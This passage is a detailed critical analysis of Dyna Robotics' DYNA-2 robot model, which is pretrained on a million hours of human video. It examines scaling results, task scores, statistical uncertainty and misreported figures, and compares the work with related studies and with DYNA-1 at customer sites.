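*EgoScale* comes close to Dyna's claim, but its formula describes errors on human video. The researchers showed that robot performance followed the same trend, but they didn't fit a formula to it. *HumanScale* is a bigger problem for Dyna's claim because it reported a scaling law from human data to robots in June 2026, two months before Dyna did. Its researchers pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of human video, post-trained them on robot recordings and measured how well they predicted robot movements.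 The error fell steadily as the amount of human video increased, including on tasks left out of post-training, and the researchers fitted a slope to the decline.

| Work | Date in 2026 | Most human video (hours) | What researchers measured on robots | Robot training before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | February | 20,854 | Task completion | Yes |
| *HumanScale* | June | 5,000 | Prediction error | Yes |
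| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | August | About 53,000 | Task scores | Yes |
| DYNA-2's prediction test | August | 1,000,000 | Prediction error | No |

Dyna's result is new both in scale, with up to 200 times as much human video as *HumanScale* used, and in what Dyna measured. *Open-HumanWAM*, by outside researchers, describes Dyna's contribution as scaling to a million hours with better prediction on robot data the model had never seen. In the other three studies, the models had already learned from robot recordings, so their scores partly reflect how well they used those recordings. Dyna tested its models before they had learned from any robot recordings, so the fall from 0.180 to 0.117 more directly measures what a model can learn about robots from human video alone.

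## Why learning from human hands carries over to robots

It is surprising that the robot error fell at all, because a gripper can't hold or turn a bottle cap the way fingers do. The robot's arm also bends in different places from a human arm and usually moves more slowly.

But some facts about opening a bottle are the same for any body. The cap turns anticlockwise and rises as it comes loose. The wrist has to come down over the cap and rotate, and the cap has to come off before anyone can pour. A model that learns these facts from people could use them on a robot.

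Chen and colleagues divided this kind of knowledge among three models, which they pretrained on human video. One chooses wrist movements, one predicts how the scene will change in response, and one estimates how close the task is to success. The team used the models to help robots correct their own failures, and success on seven tasks across a mobile robot and a fixed arm rose from 40% to 81%. The improvement didn't come from human video alone, because the models also learned from the robots' own attempts.

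Video still leaves out force, touch and motor limits. 一水 (2026) pointed out in *看了20万小时“人类干活实录”，机器人悟了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, that no amount of footage shows how far a robot arm should turn or how hard its gripper should squeeze.

### Predicting video as well as movement

Dyna attributed the transfer to video prediction and tested this in two experiments. In one, it trained some models to predict both future video and movements, and others to predict only movements. According to gmagazine, the models trained on both did better on all 39 robot tasks, at every amount of labelled video Dyna tried.

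The 39 tasks aren't independent, because the same model makes the predictions for all of them, and a poorly trained one could lose everywhere. So if the two methods were equally good, the chance of one winning all 39 would be higher than the one in 550 billion expected for independent tasks. The fact that the result held at several data sizes is stronger evidence, since each size needed its own pair of models. Counting wins also doesn't show how large the advantage was.

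The movement-only models overfitted badly as the data grew, although more data normally reduces overfitting. Perhaps they overfitted to people. Just before someone twists a cap, their knuckles and forearm line up in a certain way, and a model can learn to predict the twist from that alone. More human video makes it better at this, but the skill doesn't help on a robot, which has no knuckles to line up. To predict the next frames, a model also has to track the cap, which turns the same way under a hand or a gripper.

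Nobody has looked inside Dyna's models to check this. It does fit *Fast-WAM*'s finding that video prediction matters mainly during training.

### Adding video without labels

In the other experiment, Dyna kept 50,000 hours of labelled video fixed and added clips without action labels, which could train only the video prediction.

| Hours of unlabelled video added | Robot MSE | Human error, compared with adding none |
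|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 104% |

With the extra clips, the model's error in predicting robot movements fell by about 65%, while its error in predicting people's movements rose by 4%. Dyna bases its argument on this contrast. The model learned something from the clips that was useful only for a body it hadn't seen. If they had made it better at predicting movements of any kind, its error on people's movements should have fallen too.

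That makes sense if the model can predict a movement from either the hand or the objects. For human video, 50,000 labelled hours had probably taught it most of what it could learn from the hand, so knowing more about objects added little. On a robot, the cues from the human hand are missing, so the model has to rely almost entirely on the objects. The small rise in error on human video might mean that the model relied a little less on hands, or just that it had a second task to learn.

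However, the first thousand hours of added video were suspiciously effective, cutting the robot error by 28% while increasing the total footage by only 2%. The model with no added video also had a strangely high error of 0.340, nearly twice the 0.180 that Dyna's smallest model on the data ladder reached with 1,000 hours in total. The most likely reason is that the ladder models learned to predict video from their labelled clips, while the model with no added video didn't learn to predict video at all. If so, adding the first thousand hours also introduced video prediction, and much of the improvement may have come from that rather than from those particular clips.

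Two other models can be compared with the ladder, provided the experiments were otherwise alike. The model with 50,000 labelled hours and 1,000 hours of extra video had a higher robot error (0.245) than the ladder model with only 1,000 hours. The additional 49,000 hours of labelled hands apparently made the model worse at robots, which is consistent with overfitting to people. The model with 50,000 hours of each kind scored 0.120, about the same as the ladder model with 100,000 hours (0.124). Labelling only half of the video seems not to have hurt performance on robots, which would save money on tracking hands in a million hours of footage.

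### Other possible explanations

Part of what looks like transfer from human hands may be knowledge of robots that the model had before training on Dyna's videos. Dyna built DYNA-2 on a video generator, and such models usually learn from enormous amounts of web video, some of which is likely to show robot arms. Google's Veo, for example, could already animate a robot arm. So although Dyna's million hours contain no robots, the video generator may well have been trained on footage of some. Training DYNA-2 to predict video could help preserve that knowledge, which training on movements alone could overwrite.

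Dyna could test this by repeating the experiment with a video network that has never trained on web video. It could also test this with less compute by freezing the video network and training only the action network, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

It is also possible that any additional task would have helped by keeping the model from fitting human hands too closely. Dyna could test this by replacing the added clips with 50,000 hours of dashcam video. If the robot error fell just as far, the improvement would have had little to do with people handling objects. I expect dashcam video would help somewhat less, but no published result settles the question.

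Variety is another possible explanation. The added clips brought new rooms, lighting and camera angles, and training on them may make a model less prone to errors in a robot's workplace, whether or not it predicts video. For other teams, unlabelled video helped in *Ego4WAM* but did little in *DreamDojo*.

A lower error could also mean that the model had only learned to predict slower movement. People move faster than robots and pause less, so a model that predicts movement at a human pace will overshoot on a robot even when it predicts the right kind of movement. Learning to predict video could make the model better at estimating the pace from previous frames. A baseline that always predicts no movement would be a useful comparison, because an error of 0.120 would mean little if the baseline's error were 0.130.

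### The repeat with 250,000 labelled hours

Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 hours of labelled video. Adding 750,000 hours of unlabelled video cut the robot error by about 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084. The gain was much smaller than in the earlier experiment, although Dyna added 15 times as much video.

Both errors are lower than the 0.117 of the ladder's million-hour model, even though the first came from a model trained on a quarter as much video. gmagazine doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that Dyna used a different setup for these models, for example by making them larger or training them for longer.

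Alternatively, the 250,000 hours may have had the best labels. If tracking errors spoiled many of the ladder's labels, a model could do better by learning movements from the cleanest quarter and using the rest only for video prediction. This would explain both scores and mean that bad labels make the model worse. But it remains a guess until Dyna compares the two approaches in otherwise identical models.

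The starting error of 0.10 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.340 in the smaller experiment. Labelled video alone can't explain the improvement if movement-only models get worse as the data grows, so the model in the repeat was probably already predicting video on its labelled clips at the start. If so, the 16% is a better estimate of what more footage adds, and most of the 65% came from introducing video prediction rather than from more footage.

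### Whether the model needs robot data first

Physical Intelligence, the American company that developed π0.5, found that human video helped only after a model had learned from a wide variety of robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 14 hours of human video for four tasks, each of which included something that the robot recordings lacked. For example, the robots put eggs into cartons, but only the people sorted them by colour. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of the human video and the most similar robot recordings.

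| Task | Robot recordings only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unseen home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unseen home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes this as roughly a doubling, which fits the two tidying tasks better than the other two.

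The researchers then repeated the test with versions of the model pretrained on less varied robot data. With none of that data, or a quarter of its variety, adding human video didn't help. On the dresser task, it may have done harm until pretraining included more than half of the variety. The benefit became clear at three quarters, and grew again when pretraining included other types of robot. On the egg task, policies trained without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the robot pretraining data, but policies trained with human video kept improving as more was added.

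Kareer and colleagues also plotted the model's internal features for human and robot images on a two-dimensional map, where similar images should appear close together. The human and robot images formed separate groups after little pretraining but overlapped after more varied pretraining. This fits the idea that a model has to see many bodies before it can ignore the differences between them. But such maps can distort distances, and the overlap could be a side effect of a generally better model.

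The same experiments suggest that human video helps the robot both choose the next step and carry it out. In the tidying tasks, one part of the model picks the next step in words and another part moves the arm. Giving human video to only one part worked less well than giving it to both. When only the part that picks the steps had it, the robot would respond to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the part that moves the arm had it, the model kept generating instructions to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so. The egg and table tasks used no written steps, so what the robot gained from human video in those tasks must have come through the predicted movements.

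Dyna's models, by contrast, improved at predicting robot movements without any robot data. Two differences between the projects may explain this. The 14 hours of human video used with π0.5 can't teach a model much about movement in general, and even the smallest set on Dyna's ladder had about 70 times as much. Also, without robot pretraining, π0.5 starts from a model of images and text that has never had to produce an action, while DYNA-2 starts from a video model. Perhaps a model needs to learn from a large variety of movement first, and it matters less whether people or robots supply it. Both projects used a large, varied dataset first and a small, targeted one later. Dyna's large dataset came from people and its small one from robots, while Physical Intelligence did the reverse.

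The two companies' results don't show whether adding some robot data early in training would improve DYNA-2. *EgoScale* suggests that it might, because its large-scale human pretraining worked best when followed by a smaller stage with matched human and robot recordings. Dyna skipped that stage and went straight to robot recordings. It could test the idea by adding a few thousand hours of robot data to the 100,000-hour set and measuring how performance changes on robots that are in neither dataset.

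### Five hours of each

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tested human video with far less data. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on five hours of robot recordings, with or without another five hours of video of people doing the same tasks, and reported results for two of the tasks.

| Task and conditions | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
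|---|---|---|
| Object into container, familiar | 70% | 60% |
| Object into container, new | 20% | 40% |
| Cup onto saucer, familiar | 65% | 55% |
| Cup onto saucer, new | 30% | 45% |

Human video helped in new conditions and hurt a little in familiar ones. Dyna's added-video experiment showed a similar pattern, with a large gain on the unfamiliar body and a small loss on the familiar one. Doriwala and colleagues suggest that the human video showed the policy more ways the same task can look, but made it somewhat less precise on the robot's own narrow set of examples.

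They call the results conclusive, which is too strong. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per condition. If so, the ten-point loss in familiar conditions is two fewer successes, and the gain on the container task is four more. The policy trained with human video also had twice as much data. Another five hours of robot recordings in varied scenes might have helped more, although they would have cost more to collect. And because π0.5 had already learned from many robots, the test can't show whether human video would have helped without them.

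### Human hours against robot hours

If varied movement matters most, human video might be better for pretraining than the same number of hours of robot recordings. *HumanScale* tested this by pretraining one world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several types of robot. Both then learned 15 tasks from 1,500 robot demonstrations.

On new recordings of those 15 tasks, prediction errors were similar after training on human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On 25 other tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video (0.0204 against 0.0254). Adding more human video kept reducing the error on those unfamiliar tasks, while adding more robot data made no consistent difference. This supports Dyna's decision to leave robot data out of pretraining, at least where that data comes from a limited number of laboratories.

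The comparison favours human video in two ways. People work faster than teleoperated robots, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, while 100 hours of robot data contained only 8,000. Matching the datasets by number of sequences instead of hours might have narrowed the gap, though a company with a fixed budget would care more about cost, and human hours are cheaper. The researchers also excluded the test tasks from the robot pretraining data, but they don't describe doing the same for the human video, which may well show people doing some of those tasks.

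The paper's abstract is misleading about the results on real robots. It reports success rates "52.5% and 90% higher" in a sentence about models with the same amount of pretraining data, which suggests that human video beat robot data by that much. The researchers compared a model pretrained on human video with one that had no pretraining on human or robot data. Pretraining on human video raised the success rate from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with new ones. Those gains are impressive, but the evidence that human video beats robot data comes only from prediction errors.

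### Whether a human shape helps

Jason Ma thinks a robot gains more from human data if its body is more like a person's. A robot with cameras at head height sees roughly what the collectors' headsets recorded, and arms of human length can follow the same path to a shelf. With five fingers, it can hold scissors the way the people in the videos do.

But the robot's body as a whole may matter less than a few particular similarities. Kareer and colleagues compared human video with 400 recordings from a UR5, a common industrial arm, as training data for a different arm that had to clear a table. Both improved the result by a similar amount, even though the UR5 looks far more like the other arm than a person does. Neither was as good as recordings from the arm itself. This was only one task, so it isn't strong evidence against Ma, but similarity in shape evidently isn't the only thing that determines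 how useful training data is.

The camera's position seems to matter a lot, and it is easy to change. Doriwala and colleagues put the robot's camera at the height and angle of the collectors' headsets. When their results became poor at one point, they spent hours debugging before they found that someone had bumped the camera mount slightly out of place. Developers can also make the human recordings more like the robot's. Kareer and colleagues strapped small cameras to the collectors' wrists to match those on the robot arms, which helped on the dresser and table tasks but made little difference on the other two.

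Finger movements are harder to transfer with DYNA-2 because its labels leave them out, so a robot hand can benefit from them only indirectly, through video prediction. *EgoScale*, which did label the fingers, should gain more from a human-like hand. But such a hand has many more joints, and the model has to learn to control their motors from robot recordings. Dyna could test Ma's view fairly by fitting the same arms with a gripper and then a five-fingered hand, using the same tasks for both, and checking which improves more when the human video increases from 1,000 hours to a million.

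### Where force and touch must come from

Even a robot with perfectly human hands would have to learn how hard to squeeze, because a light grip and a firm one can look exactly the same in the video. Suppose the robot lifts a half-kilogram bottle between two fingers. Friction at the two contacts has to hold up the bottle's weight, about 4.9 newtons. If friction at each contact can support half of the squeezing force, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and friction can support only a quarter, each finger has to press with at least 9.8 newtons.

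Force is easier to see in video when the object is soft. A sponge flattens and a paper cup buckles. A person's effort can also be visible, as when someone strains to open a stiff lid. A model that predicts video has some reason to learn these signs, so force isn't completely absent from its training. But the signs appear after the hand has squeezed, which is too late to avoid breaking an egg.

Kareer and colleagues dealt with the problem by leaving grip out of the human data. They found it too hard to judge from video how far open a hand was while it held something, so the model learned to use its gripper from robot recordings alone. In the egg task, the model learned the rule about colours from the human data and learned from the robot recordings how to grip the eggs without crushing them. This division works when the robot has already handled similar objects, but it wouldn't help with something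 that only the people on film had touched.

Robot recordings don't fully solve the problem either, because operators often can't feel what the robot is holding and may squeeze harder than they need to. Gloves with pressure sensors could record a person's grip directly, but they would lose much of the cost advantage of ordinary video. A robot can also learn from its own mistakes, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, and a dropped bottle is a clear sign of too little force. DYNA-2's pretraining includes none of these kinds of data, so anything the model learns about force on a particular robot must come from at most ten hours of recordings per task.

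## Adapting the model to real robots

To test whether more human video makes robots better at real tasks, Dyna took models pretrained on different amounts of video and post-trained each on 14 tasks, using at most ten hours of robot recordings per task. The average score rose from 20% for the model pretrained on 1,000 hours to 53% for the one pretrained on a million, according to gmagazine. Increasing the video from 100,000 hours to a million added eight points, mostly from one task in which the robot had to turn a key in a lockbox.

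### What post-training involves

For each task, the pretrained model continues training on teleoperation recordings until it can produce similar movements. The robot then works alone, carrying out one action chunk after another.

The 14 tasks together used at most 140 hours of robot data, so the largest model trained on at least 7,000 hours of human video for every hour of robot data. By comparison, Ai2, an American research institute, has released more than 720 hours of demonstrations on the same type of robot arm.

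A fair comparison needs identical post-training for every model. Dyna set the same limit on robot data for all four, but gmagazine doesn't report whether they also trained for the same number of steps. Another project, *$\lambda_0$* (2026), used stricter controls, varying the amount of human data for a humanoid robot while keeping the robot recordings, the number of post-training updates and the list of tests fixed.

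### No human video at this stage

Dyna used only robot recordings in post-training. Many developers mix in other data, a practice called co-training. Lin, Arora and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models* that co-training exposes a model to situations missing from the robot recordings, without the cost of collecting more recordings.

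Leaving human video out of post-training makes the four models easier to compare. Suppose Dyna had added an hour of people opening bottles to each model's post-training. The 1,000-hour pretraining set might have contained very little similar video, while the million-hour set probably contained a great deal. The extra hour would therefore help the 1,000-hour model more and hide part of the benefit of a larger pretraining set. When post-training uses only robot data, any difference between the models has to come from pretraining or chance.

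Dyna's approach is also cheaper to use, because nobody has to film people doing each new task in a way that matches the robot. But a model may forget some of what it learned from people while it trains only on a robot, so the 53% may be lower than the same pretrained model could reach with co-training.

### From wrists and grips to motors

The model learned from labels for people's wrist movements and grip, but a robot needs motor commands. gmagazine doesn't describe how Dyna converts one into the other. Dyna compared the models' predictions with recordings from robot arms before any robot training, so the human labels and the robot movements must already have shared a format, probably wrist pose and grip.

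The conversion is fairly simple for a robot with a gripper. A six-joint arm has just enough joints to match the six numbers that describe any wrist pose within its reach. Standard software can calculate the joint angles, and the grip signal sets how far the gripper opens. Chen and colleagues used this kind of output on a mobile robot and a fixed arm.

A robot hand with 20 joints is much harder to control this way, because one number for grip can't determine 20 joint angles. Developers can solve this by replacing the layers that read and write movements. *$\lambda_0$* trained its model with layers made for human data, then swapped in layers for the robot, while the rest of the network kept what it had learned. If Dyna did something similar, the new layers had to learn everything about the fingers from the robot recordings.

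### The three robots

The first robot was a pair of six-joint YAM arms with two-pronged grippers. I2RT makes the arms, and other researchers use them too. For example, robocurve trained *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, a version of NVIDIA's DreamZero, to control them using 5,145 of Ai2's recordings. An outside laboratory could therefore buy the same hardware and attempt the same tasks, although it couldn't get Dyna's model.

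For the second, Dyna replaced the grippers with WUJI-2 hands, which have 20 joints each. This raises the number of values the robot controls from 14 to 52. Jason Ma told the podcast 硅谷101 (Silicon Valley 101), in the interview that TMTPost published, that Dyna's work with such hands is purely basic research because the hardware isn't mature enough for customers. Operators also find the hands slower and much harder to steer than grippers, so recordings are harder to get.

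The third was a semi-humanoid prototype. Ma described combining a human-like upper body with a wheeled base as a compromise that keeps much of the benefit of human data without legs or complicated hands. In October 2026, Dyna previewed a semi-humanoid called Taku, which it says can load washing machines, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves, ABC News reported in *Meet Taku* (2026). Taku may be a later version of the prototype, but Dyna hasn't said so.

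gmagazine assigns only the bottle-cap task to a particular robot, the one with five-fingered hands. The published average combines all three robots, so it can't show whether the semi-humanoid gained more from human video than the stationary arms did, as Ma's view would predict.

### Scores on the 14 tasks

The tasks resemble jobs in kitchens, shops and warehouses, and include scooping food, clearing trays of rubbish, packing first-aid kits, putting together totes (storage boxes), tying rope, preparing hangers and getting a particular drink from a fridge. gmagazine gives results for three of them and the average for all 14. The second row below is calculated from the others and assumes every task counts equally.

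| | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 tasks | 20% | 28% | 45% | 53% |
| Average without the lockbox | 22% | 30% | 48% | 50% |
| Turning the lockbox key | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Untwisting a bottle cap | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting a drink from the fridge | 58% | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Dyna calls these scores "normalized", but gmagazine doesn't explain how Dyna calculated them or how many attempts each task had. A score is most likely the share of possible points earned, which would allow partial credit on tasks with several steps. The scores can't be percentages of the best model's score on each task, because the million-hour model would then have scored 100% on the nine tasks where it was best, and those alone would put its average at 64% or more.

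The lockbox and bottle-cap scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts each. The drink scores match 7, 9, 10 and 10 out of 12, which suggests 12 attempts each. If the other tasks had similarly few attempts, differences of 10 or 20 points on a single task mean little.

Without the lockbox, the average rose by about two points between 100,000 hours and a million, which could easily be chance. So for most of these tasks, there is no clear evidence that the last tenfold increase helped. The evidence for the earlier increases looks much stronger, especially for the step from 10,000 to 100,000 hours. That step added 18 points, again excluding the lockbox, and the error in predicting robot movements also fell most there.

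*Open-HumanWAM* found a steadier improvement in a similar experiment on RoboTwin, a set of simulated robot tasks. It compared models pretrained on between 100 and 10,000 hours of egocentric video, all with the same post-training. The success rate was 69.5% with no egocentric video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000. It rose linearly with the logarithm of the hours, by about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The experiment stopped at 10,000 hours, where Dyna's robots began to improve fastest, so the two results are compatible.

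### The lockbox

No model before the million-hour model had ever turned the key. If each model had ten attempts, luck in the attempts is very unlikely to explain the jump from zero successes to nine. If two models were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the chance that all nine would be the million-hour model's is about one in 17,000.

The models' average error in predicting robot movements fell by only 6% over the same step. The success rate can change much faster partly because the robot has to do everything right in the same attempt. It must hold the key at the right angle, find the slot, push the key in straight and turn it without letting it slip. Suppose this takes 20 correct movements in a row. If each has an 85% chance of being right, the robot succeeds in 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of attempts. If each has a 99.5% chance, it succeeds in about 90%.

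But in this example, the chance of getting a movement wrong falls thirtyfold, from 15% to 0.5%, so a 6% drop in average error can't explain the jump by itself. The model may have improved more at the moments that determine success than it did on average. If putting in and turning the key takes two seconds of a 30-second task, halving the error during those two seconds lowers the average error over the whole task by only about 3%. The prediction test also covered a separate set of 39 tasks and took place before any post-training.

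Learning to try again could also cause a jump. A robot that finds the slot on one try in five will succeed about 89% of the time if it backs off and tries up to ten times. This behaviour would hardly affect the prediction test, in which the model never has a mistake to correct.

Another possible explanation is an unusually good training run. *$\lambda_0$* states that it used one run for each amount of data and has no error bars, and gmagazine mentions only one Dyna result for each amount. Pretraining the million-hour model again would be very expensive. Repeating only the post-training would be much cheaper, since the lockbox task has at most ten hours of recordings. If the 100,000-hour model failed in every one of several repeats, luck in post-training would be an unlikely explanation.

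A score with partial credit would also help explain the jump at a million hours. The smaller models may have got the key into the lock but failed to turn it, or they may never have picked it up. In the first case, the jump is the end of a gradual improvement that the score didn't measure. In the second, the model learned several new skills between 100,000 and a million hours, which would be much more surprising. It would also make it harder to predict which tasks a model trained on ten million hours could do, since the scores up to 100,000 hours gave no sign that more video would enable a model to open the lockbox.

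### The bottle cap

In the bottle-cap task, two robot hands had to hold the bottle and twist the cap. The model had only about ten minutes of demonstrations to learn from. If each took 20 seconds, that was about 30 examples for learning to control 40 finger joints.

Success rose from 10% for the smallest model to 50% for the largest. With ten attempts per model, the last step from 40% to 50% is one extra success, which could easily be luck. Combining the models in pairs is more informative. The two smaller ones would have succeeded twice in 20 attempts, and the two larger ones nine times. If model size made no difference, a gap at least that large in the larger models' favour would occur in only about one in 65 experiments.

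This is striking because Dyna's labels contained almost nothing about how fingers turn a cap. Video prediction may have taught the larger models how a cap comes loose, or the wrist labels may have taught them how the two hands work together. Either would leave less to learn from the ten minutes of robot recordings. Half of the attempts still failed, though the 13 minutes in Dyna's announcement may suggest that the robot had mastered the task.

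### The tasks where more video didn't win

The million-hour model was best on nine of the 14 tasks. If all four models were equally good, each would be best on three or four, so nine is strong evidence that it beats the smallest models. It is much weaker evidence that it beats the 100,000-hour model. If those two were equally good and one of them was always best, the million-hour model would still be best on nine or more tasks about one time in five.

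Some of the other five results may be ties. The two largest models both scored 83% at getting the drink, and gmagazine doesn't say how Dyna counted ties. Others may be due to bad luck. With ten attempts each, a model that succeeds 60% of the time will score lower than one that succeeds 50% of the time in about a quarter of comparisons, and will tie in another 16%.

It is also possible that more human video wouldn't fix what now limits those tasks. A gripper may not be able to hold the rope properly, or the operators' recordings may not show enough ways to recover from a mistake. The names and scores of the five tasks would help explain the declines, because a fall from 80% to 70% can easily be chance, while a fall from 80% to 20% would suggest that extra pretraining can do harm.

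### Why the published figures differ

Dyna Robotics announced results "aggregated over 15 benchmark tasks", but gmagazine and *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* both found 14 in the technical report. Dyna may have dropped a task or counted one differently, but no one has explained the difference. Dyna also said in the announcement that models with more human data "consistently performed better", which is true of the average but not of every task.

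The 13 minutes of bottle-cap demonstrations in the announcement may be the full recording time, and the ten minutes in the technical report may be what remained after editing.

The most misleading figure is the rise "from 20% to 80–90%". The announcement attributes it to "high-precision manufacturing tasks", but *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* traced it to a single task. That task can't be the lockbox, which started at 0%, or the bottle cap, which ended at 50%. Because the 14-task average also started at 20%, a reader could assume that the average rose to 80% or 90%, when it reached only 53%.

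Trade publications such as Electronics For You repeated the range and kept the reference to manufacturing. *DYNA-2人形机器人模型发布成功率90% 产业链爆发在即* (2026), published by CFi.CN (中财网), gave 90% as the model's general success rate, including in the headline. Two days earlier, the site had correctly reported 90% as the result for turning the lockbox key.

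## How DYNA-2 performs at work and against DYNA-1

In the tests on different amounts of video, Dyna compared DYNA-2 only with smaller versions of itself. Dyna also compared it with DYNA-1, the VLA already folding laundry for customers, on seven tasks and again at customers' sites. DYNA-2 did better in both comparisons.

| Test | DYNA-1 | DYNA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks: success rate relative to DYNA-1 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
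| Seven tasks: average grade relative to DYNA-1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Seven tasks: direct comparisons won (6% tied) | 29% | 65% |
| Quality pass rate in house | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Quality pass rate at unseen customer sites | 46% | 87% |

### The seven-task comparison

Dyna built DYNA-1 on Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained on images and text. To compare DYNA-1 with an early version of DYNA-2, Dyna trained both on the same pretraining data and robot recordings, with the same settings. It tested three checkpoints of each model (copies saved at different points in pretraining) on seven tasks.

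Both models learned from the same data, so this test compares a VLA with a world-action model. It doesn't show how much a million hours of human video helps. *DSWAM*, a paper on another world-action model, reports that fair tests of the two types on real robots are lacking because existing systems usually differ in data, robots and test procedures.

The two models still weren't fully matched, because DYNA-2 started from a video generator and DYNA-1 from a model of images and text, so they had learned different things before Dyna's training began. Dyna trained both models for the same number of steps, but each step probably takes more computation for DYNA-2, which has to predict video. With equal computation, DYNA-1 might have trained for more steps and narrowed the performance gap.

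Dyna calls the result a lower bound on the advantage of a world-action model because it had tuned its training process for the VLA. The best learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) can differ between types of model, so DYNA-2 may well do better with its own settings. But "lower bound" is too strong, because lucky attempts or the difference in computing could have made DYNA-2's lead look too large.

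The direct comparisons are hard to interpret because it is unclear how many there were. Seven tasks and three checkpoints make 21 pairings, but no whole number of wins out of 21 rounds to 65%. The smallest total that fits all three percentages is 17, with 11 wins for DYNA-2, five for DYNA-1 and one tie. If Dyna compared 17 pairs, two equally good models would produce a result at least that favourable to DYNA-2 about one time in ten. If it compared hundreds of individual attempts, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

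### What "1.55 times" measures

In its corrected announcement, Dyna Robotics described the 1.55 as the ratio of the two models' "customer-quality pass rate" and said that both had a task success rate of 99.9%. The success rates in its technical report also have a ratio of 1.55.

A hotel may reject a towel that a robot has finished folding and stacking, because the edges don't line up or the stack leans. If the robot finishes all 100 towels and the hotel accepts 60, the success rate is 100% when measured by towels finished and 60% when measured by towels accepted.

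The 1.55 must refer to something like the second standard, because if both models finished 99.9% of tasks, the ratio of their completion rates would be 1.00. The two descriptions agree if "success" in the technical report means a result good enough for a customer.

The average grade rose by only 12%, but the pass rate could still have risen much more. Suppose a customer grades 20 towels from each model out of ten, giving nine to each good towel and six to each bad one, and accepts only the good ones. If DYNA-1 folds 11 good towels and DYNA-2 folds 17, the number accepted rises by 55%, while the average grade rises from 7.65 to 8.55, or about 12%.

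The 99.9% success rate looks out of place in this test. A model that fails once needs at least 667 attempts for its rate to round to 99.9%, or about 32 for each combination of task and checkpoint. Dyna may have run that many, but the figure of 99.9% could also come from longer runs of a familiar job such as folding.

Dyna didn't publish the pass rates behind the ratio. DYNA-1's can't have been above about 65%, or DYNA-2's would be above 100%. The ratio fits a rise from 60% to 93%, which would remove more than four fifths of the rejects. It also fits a rise from 20% to 31%, which would leave the robot failing too often for customers to rent it.

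### At customers' sites

The customer-site test is closer to what a business would experience. Dyna gave both models the same amount of post-training, and both met Dyna's production criteria nearly every time in house. At customer sites neither model had seen, DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time and DYNA-1 46%, so an employee would have had to redo 13 of every 100 items from DYNA-2 and 54 of every 100 from DYNA-1.

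DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 performed equally well in the company's own building, but DYNA-1 failed more than half the time when the room changed. This shows that a company can learn little about how its robots will perform in different surroundings by testing them in-house.

Dyna had been confident about DYNA-1 in new places. In September 2025, The Robot Report quoted chief executive Lindon Gao as saying that "it simply works out of the box, with no additional data". Gao may have meant only that the robot finished its tasks, which a pass rate of 46% doesn't strictly contradict, but a laundromat owner would probably have taken him to mean that the work would be acceptable too.

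Dyna's announcement doesn't name the task or give the number of attempts. It mentions "a zero-shot customer deployment", which suggests a single site, but the technical report's figures refer to more than one. If both models made the same number of attempts and the percentages are simply passes divided by attempts, the smallest number that fits is 39 each, with 34 passes for DYNA-2 and 18 for DYNA-1. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large in DYNA-2's favour in well under one in a thousand such comparisons.

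The number of sites matters more. At a single laundry, every attempt would involve the same lamps and tables, and one feature that DYNA-1 handled badly could account for much of the gap. If DYNA-2 also did better at five or ten different sites, a feature of one site could no longer explain the difference.

On-site operators who had no part in developing the models graded the results, which makes the test more credible than if the engineers had graded it. It is unclear whether the operators worked for Dyna or the customer, and whether they knew which model was running. If they knew, they may have graded the new model more leniently.

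In its announcement, Dyna promises "production-level speeds and quality" at new sites. The 87% pass rate is a big improvement but still well below the near-perfect in-house result. Dyna gave no speed for DYNA-2, although co-founder York Yang had said in RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that customers want performance "measured by speed and quality". DYNA-1 worked at about 60% of human speed in 2025. At that pace, a robot with a 46% pass rate would produce about 28% as many acceptable items per hour as a person who makes no mistakes. An 87% pass rate would raise this to 52%, if DYNA-2 is no slower.

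### Disturbances and instructions

Dyna also disturbed the robots while they chopped food and cleared workspaces. According to the announcement, DYNA-2 recovered without help, while the VLA "failed in a single loop" and needed a person to get it going again. Dyna didn't describe the disturbances or count how often each model recovered.

Robots at work need to recover from disruptions because people bump tables and move things. If someone pushes a carrot aside, a robot that has learned only a smooth sequence of cuts may keep chopping the empty board. DYNA-2 was trained on video that includes people handling objects that slip or roll away, which could help. DYNA-2 succeeded in one demonstration and DYNA-1 failed in another, but two demonstrations are too few to tell how often either would recover in a real kitchen.

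The other test measured whether robots follow instructions when each command requires a different motion. A robot can often ignore its instructions and still do well, because a pile of towels on a table nearly always needs folding. But when one command is to open a bottle and another is to tip it over, the robot can't tell which to do from the scene alone.

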